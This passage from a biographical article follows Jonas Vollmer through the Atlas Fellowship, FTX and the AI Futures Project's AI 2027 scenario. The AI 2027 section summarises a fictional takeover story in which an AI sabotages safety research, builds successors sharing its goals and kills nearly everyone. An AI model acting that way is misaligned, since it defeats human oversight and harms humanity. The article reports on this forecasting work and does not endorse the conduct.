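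The scholarship drew questions about giving so much money to teenagers. The organizers put the after-tax award into a trust fund, from which fellows aged 18 or over could request money each year for purposes such as tuition, travel or the cost of an unpaid internship. One commenter disliked the $500 reward for nominating a student who got in, because it might encourage people to exaggerate. The organizers answered that nominations helped students hear about the program and played no part in admissions.

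Selection in 2023 began with a form that took up to an hour, followed by two to five hours of written questions and at least one video interview. The organizers looked for intellectual ability, independence, curiosity and a willingness to change one's mind. Competition medals and high test scores helped but were not essential. In one sample puzzle, Brett, who has a certain gene, is analyzing the genes of Carmen, who may or may not have it, and Carmen is analyzing those of Darius, who does not. The question is whether anyone with the gene is analyzing someone without it. The answer is yes, because if Carmen lacks the gene, Brett is analyzing someone without it, and if she has it, she is analyzing Darius.

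According to the fellowship's website, it had 111 fellows from 18 countries in 2022. The website describes the fellowship as highly selective but doesn't give the number of applicants. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a profile of the charity, lists 106 fellows and describes five 11-day programs, four in Berkeley and one in Britain. Students discussed probability, economic history, global poverty and risks from AI.

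FTX went bankrupt that November. The scholarship fell to $10,000 for the fellowship's second year, according to the 2023 edition of *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, and the website listed only Open Philanthropy as a funder. The loss of FTX money probably explains the cut. Open Philanthropy had added $1.8 million after its original grant.

In November 2023 Vollmer announced that there would be no more programs. The Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), which he signed, gave three reasons. He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but funding was unlikely to allow it. The program had helped fellows pursue ambitious projects, though less than he had hoped. He and other staff also expected to achieve more by working on AI safety. The letter mentioned a thorough evaluation of the program's impact but gave none of its findings. The website quotes fellows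 who called the program life-changing, but the organizers chose those quotes, and students this talented might have done well anyway. Vollmer's admission that the results fell short of his hopes is more informative, because he had little reason to understate them.

The fellowship is still closed in 2026. Some scholarship websites advertise new application dates, but these are the 2023 dates with the year changed.

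### Forecasting and confronting FTX

Vollmer had worried about FTX before he accepted its money for the fellowship. He described his concerns in April 2024 in comments on William MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024). MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's best-known advocates, had advised the Future Fund. Vollmer first recalled a forecast of a 10% chance per year that FTX would collapse and its investors, but not its customers, would lose everything. After a reader questioned whether that was alarming for a young company, he checked his records and found that he had put the yearly chance of customers losing funds at 10% in November 2021 and lowered it to 5% in March 2022. He was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud.

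Vollmer gave three reasons for becoming less worried over time, though he did not tie them specifically to the March change. FTX had survived a crash in cryptocurrency prices, the venture capital firm Sequoia had invested in it, and it had passed an audit under American accounting rules. FTX's survival was misleading, because a company can survive a crash that would otherwise ruin it by secretly using its customers' money. Sequoia's investment was also weak evidence, and MacAskill wrote that venture capitalists often have little interest in detecting fraud.

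Even at 5%, Vollmer was more worried than most. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. As with his Swiss vote forecasts, he published his numbers only after the outcome. He still lost some of his savings in the collapse. He said he knew too little about financial regulation to ask whether FTX kept customers' money separate from its own. In 2023 he came across an article from around 2018 about a broker that had mixed customers' money with that of a related trading firm. He thought that if he had read it in 2021, he would probably have suspected FTX of doing the same.

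Vollmer tried to warn people about FTX. He told one person, whom he didn't name, that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly, partly to prop up the price of its own tokens. He also passed on concerns about Bankman-Fried's risky business practices and about linking the Future Fund's name to FTX. That person later remembered little of it. Others were too busy to talk or afraid of sharing sensitive information. Vollmer concluded that he "clearly didn't try hard enough", though he was still unsure what anyone should have done.

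Another commenter argued that people whose salaries depended on FTX had reason not to look closely. Vollmer had a similar conflict of interest. Within months of his 10% forecast, he was starting a fellowship with $5 million from the Future Fund, and the foundation on whose board he reportedly sat had received FTX tokens. This doesn't show that money changed his forecast, but the conflict made him a poor person to rely on for a public warning.

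MacAskill thought effective altruists should now follow ordinary moral rules more strictly than other people do, like someone driving at 30 miles per hour in a 30 zone where nearly everyone drives at 35. Vollmer disagreed. Using the same comparison, he said Bankman-Fried had been driving at 60, and the people who noticed had failed to stop him. He thought most effective altruists could keep driving at 35 but should become much stricter with collaborators who went faster, which would take courage and skill. He also thought too much caution would make them less productive and put off entrepreneurs. Ben Millwood, another commenter, replied that MacAskill's point was about trust. He said outsiders had more reason to doubt the movement after FTX, so its members had to show more clearly that they were trustworthy.

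Vollmer's advice fits his account of FTX, in which several people had noticed warning signs. But the advice is hard to follow unless someone has the job of collecting those signs and knows how to interpret them. Vollmer had taken some of his concerns to CEA's community health team, which he thought was responsible for handling them, and found that it lacked the resources. Millwood doubted that the team could have judged whether a company was well run, since it mostly dealt with problems between people.

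## Chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project

When Vollmer closed the Atlas Fellowship in November 2023, he expected to achieve more by working on AI safety. He later became chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the future of AI. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had received one of the first grants from Vollmer's s-risk fund.

### From a blog post to an organization

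In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post about how AI might develop over the next five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it held up remarkably well for something written before ChatGPT. But Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, and they came in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, volunteered for the AI Futures Project and is not a neutral judge, but anyone can compare the 2021 post with what happened.

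OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, and he did not publish the promised sequel while he worked there. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting products ahead of safety, and set up the nonprofit that October. The forecaster Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he had already written a first draft of the sequel in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group, joined them about six months later.

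### The scenario

The group released AI 2027 in April 2025. In the story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026 and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating all its programming. China steals the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain's AI then helps build better versions of itself, and within about a year it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. OpenBrain notices signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and the AI builds successors that share its own goals, effectively controls everything by 2030, and kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon.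 In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and its AI does what people want.

Lifland said the team wrote the scenario because people often talked about an AI takeover without working out how it would happen. A concrete story gives critics something specific to dispute and reaches people who would not finish an abstract argument. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Lifland saw perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that an AI would have the particular goals described in the scenario.

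Choosing the likeliest event at every step would not have solved this. Lifland gave the example of an extreme event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out every time, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

Lifland thought the team had probably included too few such surprises.

The authors considered the race ending more likely. They added the good ending to show what success might look like, and because a single ending could have made them seem too sure of disaster. They tried to write a good ending in which making the AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not find a version that seemed politically realistic, so in the good ending humanity is lucky that a short delay is enough.

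### What Vollmer did

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Romeo Dean, a researcher who specializes in AI chips, wrote the scenario and both endings. Vollmer gave feedback throughout and helped run the tabletop exercises and build the website. Lightcone Infrastructure designed the site and did most of the web work. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. When the podcast's host asked who had done what, Lifland named the same four writers and Alexander. Hundreds of people commented on drafts, so Vollmer's feedback doesn't make him an author, though he was involved for longer than most reviewers.

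As chief operating officer, Vollmer was responsible for communications and operations. He also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, which had invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds.

The group's appeal for donations credited him with 11 years of founding and leading AI safety nonprofits, though much of his earlier work had little to do with AI.

### A tabletop exercise

The exercise that Vollmer helped run takes about four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Each plays a role, such as the US president, China or the head of the leading AI company, and tries to act as that person or government would.

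The game begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen its weights and can run its own copy, and research is speeding up in both countries. The organizers start there because it is the last part of their story that they consider close to a robust prediction. They think that governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before AI can do the work of a research engineer, and that no company's security will be good enough to keep China out. They expect governments to consider extreme measures after that point, and the players have to choose among them.

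Most games end with superintelligence. In some, the governments do little and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes pursues its own goals. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

By the 2025 appeal, the group had run about 35 exercises. Participants had included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Two people told the organizers that the exercise had led them to change careers. The exercise probably helps people notice decisions they had not thought about, but the results are weak evidence about the future because every game starts from the scenario's assumptions. The authors had also used more than a dozen earlier games to write the scenario, which would partly explain any agreement between the two.

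### Raising money

The appeal was on the funding site Manifund. Vollmer, in *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team*, asked for $1.9 million to $4.7 million to keep the group going until the end of 2026 and hire up to five more people. The target on Manifund itself was $500,000. The appeal described a donation as a bet on the team, since the group planned to try several activities before choosing among them. It gave these chances that each would become a priority in the second half of 2025:

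| Activity | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tabletop exercises, including some for senior officials in Washington | 50–75% |
| A new ending in which the US government responds wisely, with a policy playbook | 50–75% |
| Frequent blog posts | 50–75% |
| Meetings with policymakers and media appearances | 50–75% |
| Other new endings, especially one with slower AI progress | 25–50% |
| Better forecasts | 25–50% |

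Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, gave $5,000. He had been unimpressed by an early version of AI 2027 and thought too many people were working on its writing and design, but he found the finished version polished. He questioned the plan to hire more researchers and suggested hiring people who could produce content for a wide audience. He also wanted the exercise, which needed an expert to run it in person, to reach more people. Vollmer replied that the group might develop an online version for human players, another run by a language model, and a board game.

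Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made what he called a token donation. AI 2027's timeline was much faster than his own, but he found it "scarily plausible". He would have been more optimistic about the group's influence on policy if it had hired someone with substantial lobbying experience.

Most of the money came from outside the public appeal. In September 2025 Vollmer reported a $1.44 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, and $3.05 million from private donors, according to Manifund's *AI Futures Project* page. The total of $4.49 million was close to the top of the range he had asked for. Project donations recorded on Vollmer's Manifund account add up to about $44,000, or 1% of that total, and the public appeal raised less than a tenth of its target. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also promised to match the next $500,000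 in donations. Vollmer filed a final report on the project in 2026.

### Reception and the argument over dates

About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first months. The *New York Times* covered the scenario, and Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The appeal listed positive reactions from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and the policy writer Dean Ball, whose views differ from the group's. The team also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 to anyone who wrote a high-quality alternative scenario.

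Much of the criticism was about speed. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* pointed out that apparently nobody involved expected events to move as fast as they do in the scenario. When the team started writing, Kokotajlo's median for the rapid takeoff in AI research was 2027. By publication his median was 2028, though he still considered 2027 the most likely single year, because the chance of a later date was spread over many years. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed. He admitted that the team had kept the date partly because changing it would have been annoying.

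A more technical criticism concerned the timelines model published with the scenario. Part of the model extrapolates the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One version assumes that each doubling of this length takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes 10% less time. Then even an infinite number of doublings takes only

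*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = 10*d* months

If the first doubling takes five months, AI can handle tasks of any length after 50 months, whether it starts with tasks of one minute or one hour. In 2025, a pseudonymous critic on the EA Forum argued that the team had too little evidence for a curve that builds in such a strong conclusion. Lifland disagreed with the critic about method but accepted some objections and agreed to change the write-up. In July 2025, after corrections to the model, he moved his median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match top human experts, from 2031 to 2033.

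The criticism weakens the model more than the story. Lifland told the podcast that the timelines forecast came late in the project and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. He said moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The original date came from Kokotajlo's judgment that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. A flaw in the model therefore doesn't refute the date, though the model also adds little support for it.

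When the team answered readers' questions on Astral Codex Ten, one reader raised another objection, saying the story was believable only until the end of 2027. In the scenario, chip production grows slowly because it is so difficult, but robotics, medicine and weapons suddenly advance very fast in 2028, and the reader asked why the same practical obstacles wouldn't slow them too. Another reader replied that a superintelligent AI might invent much simpler ways of making things, but doubted that this would happen by 2028. The first reader's objection to the later part of the story seems stronger than the dispute about the curve, because intelligence alone can't remove the need to build and test things.

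In December 2025 the team forecast that fully automating AI research would take longer than it had first expected. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved back toward their original forecast because AI programming tools had improved quickly. An August update added data on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up researchers' work. The AI Futures Project now publishes its team's probabilities for when AI will fully automate software engineering, which are easier to test than a story with one date.

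### Views on AI policy

In his appeal, Vollmer argued that AGI might arrive within a few years and that society was not ready. He wrote that many influential people were paying almost no attention to the problem, and that those who did work on it often made avoidable mistakes because they lacked a detailed picture of what might happen. For example, they underestimated the effects of AI systems that companies use internally, or the importance of the US executive branch. Vollmer posted this argument under his name but was presenting the team's case, and he did not give a personal forecast. Alexander wrote that team members other than Kokotajlo had median forecasts in the late 2020s or early 2030s, but he did not say who held which.

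Vollmer's colleagues have since made more specific proposals. In the question session, a reader said that most people they knew had reacted to AI 2027 with despair, and asked what it would take for the team to call publicly for a pause. The team replied that it was preparing recommendations and might agree with a pause, depending on what "pause" meant. In July 2026 it published AI 2040: Plan A, with Larsen as lead author. According to the group's donation page, *AI Futures Project*, the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each country would also be able to destroy the other's computing hardware, which is meant to deter both from breaking the agreement.

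### No longer on the team page

The AI 2027 website still listed Vollmer as chief operating officer in March 2026. As of December 2026, he is no longer on the AI Futures Project's team page. Lauren Mangla, the managing director, now handles communications, hiring and the tabletop exercises, and Nicole Sanna, the chief of staff, leads operations. Sanna previously built operations systems at EA Funds and the Atlas Fellowship. Vollmer's most recent recorded position, from June 2026, is at Macroscopic Ventures.
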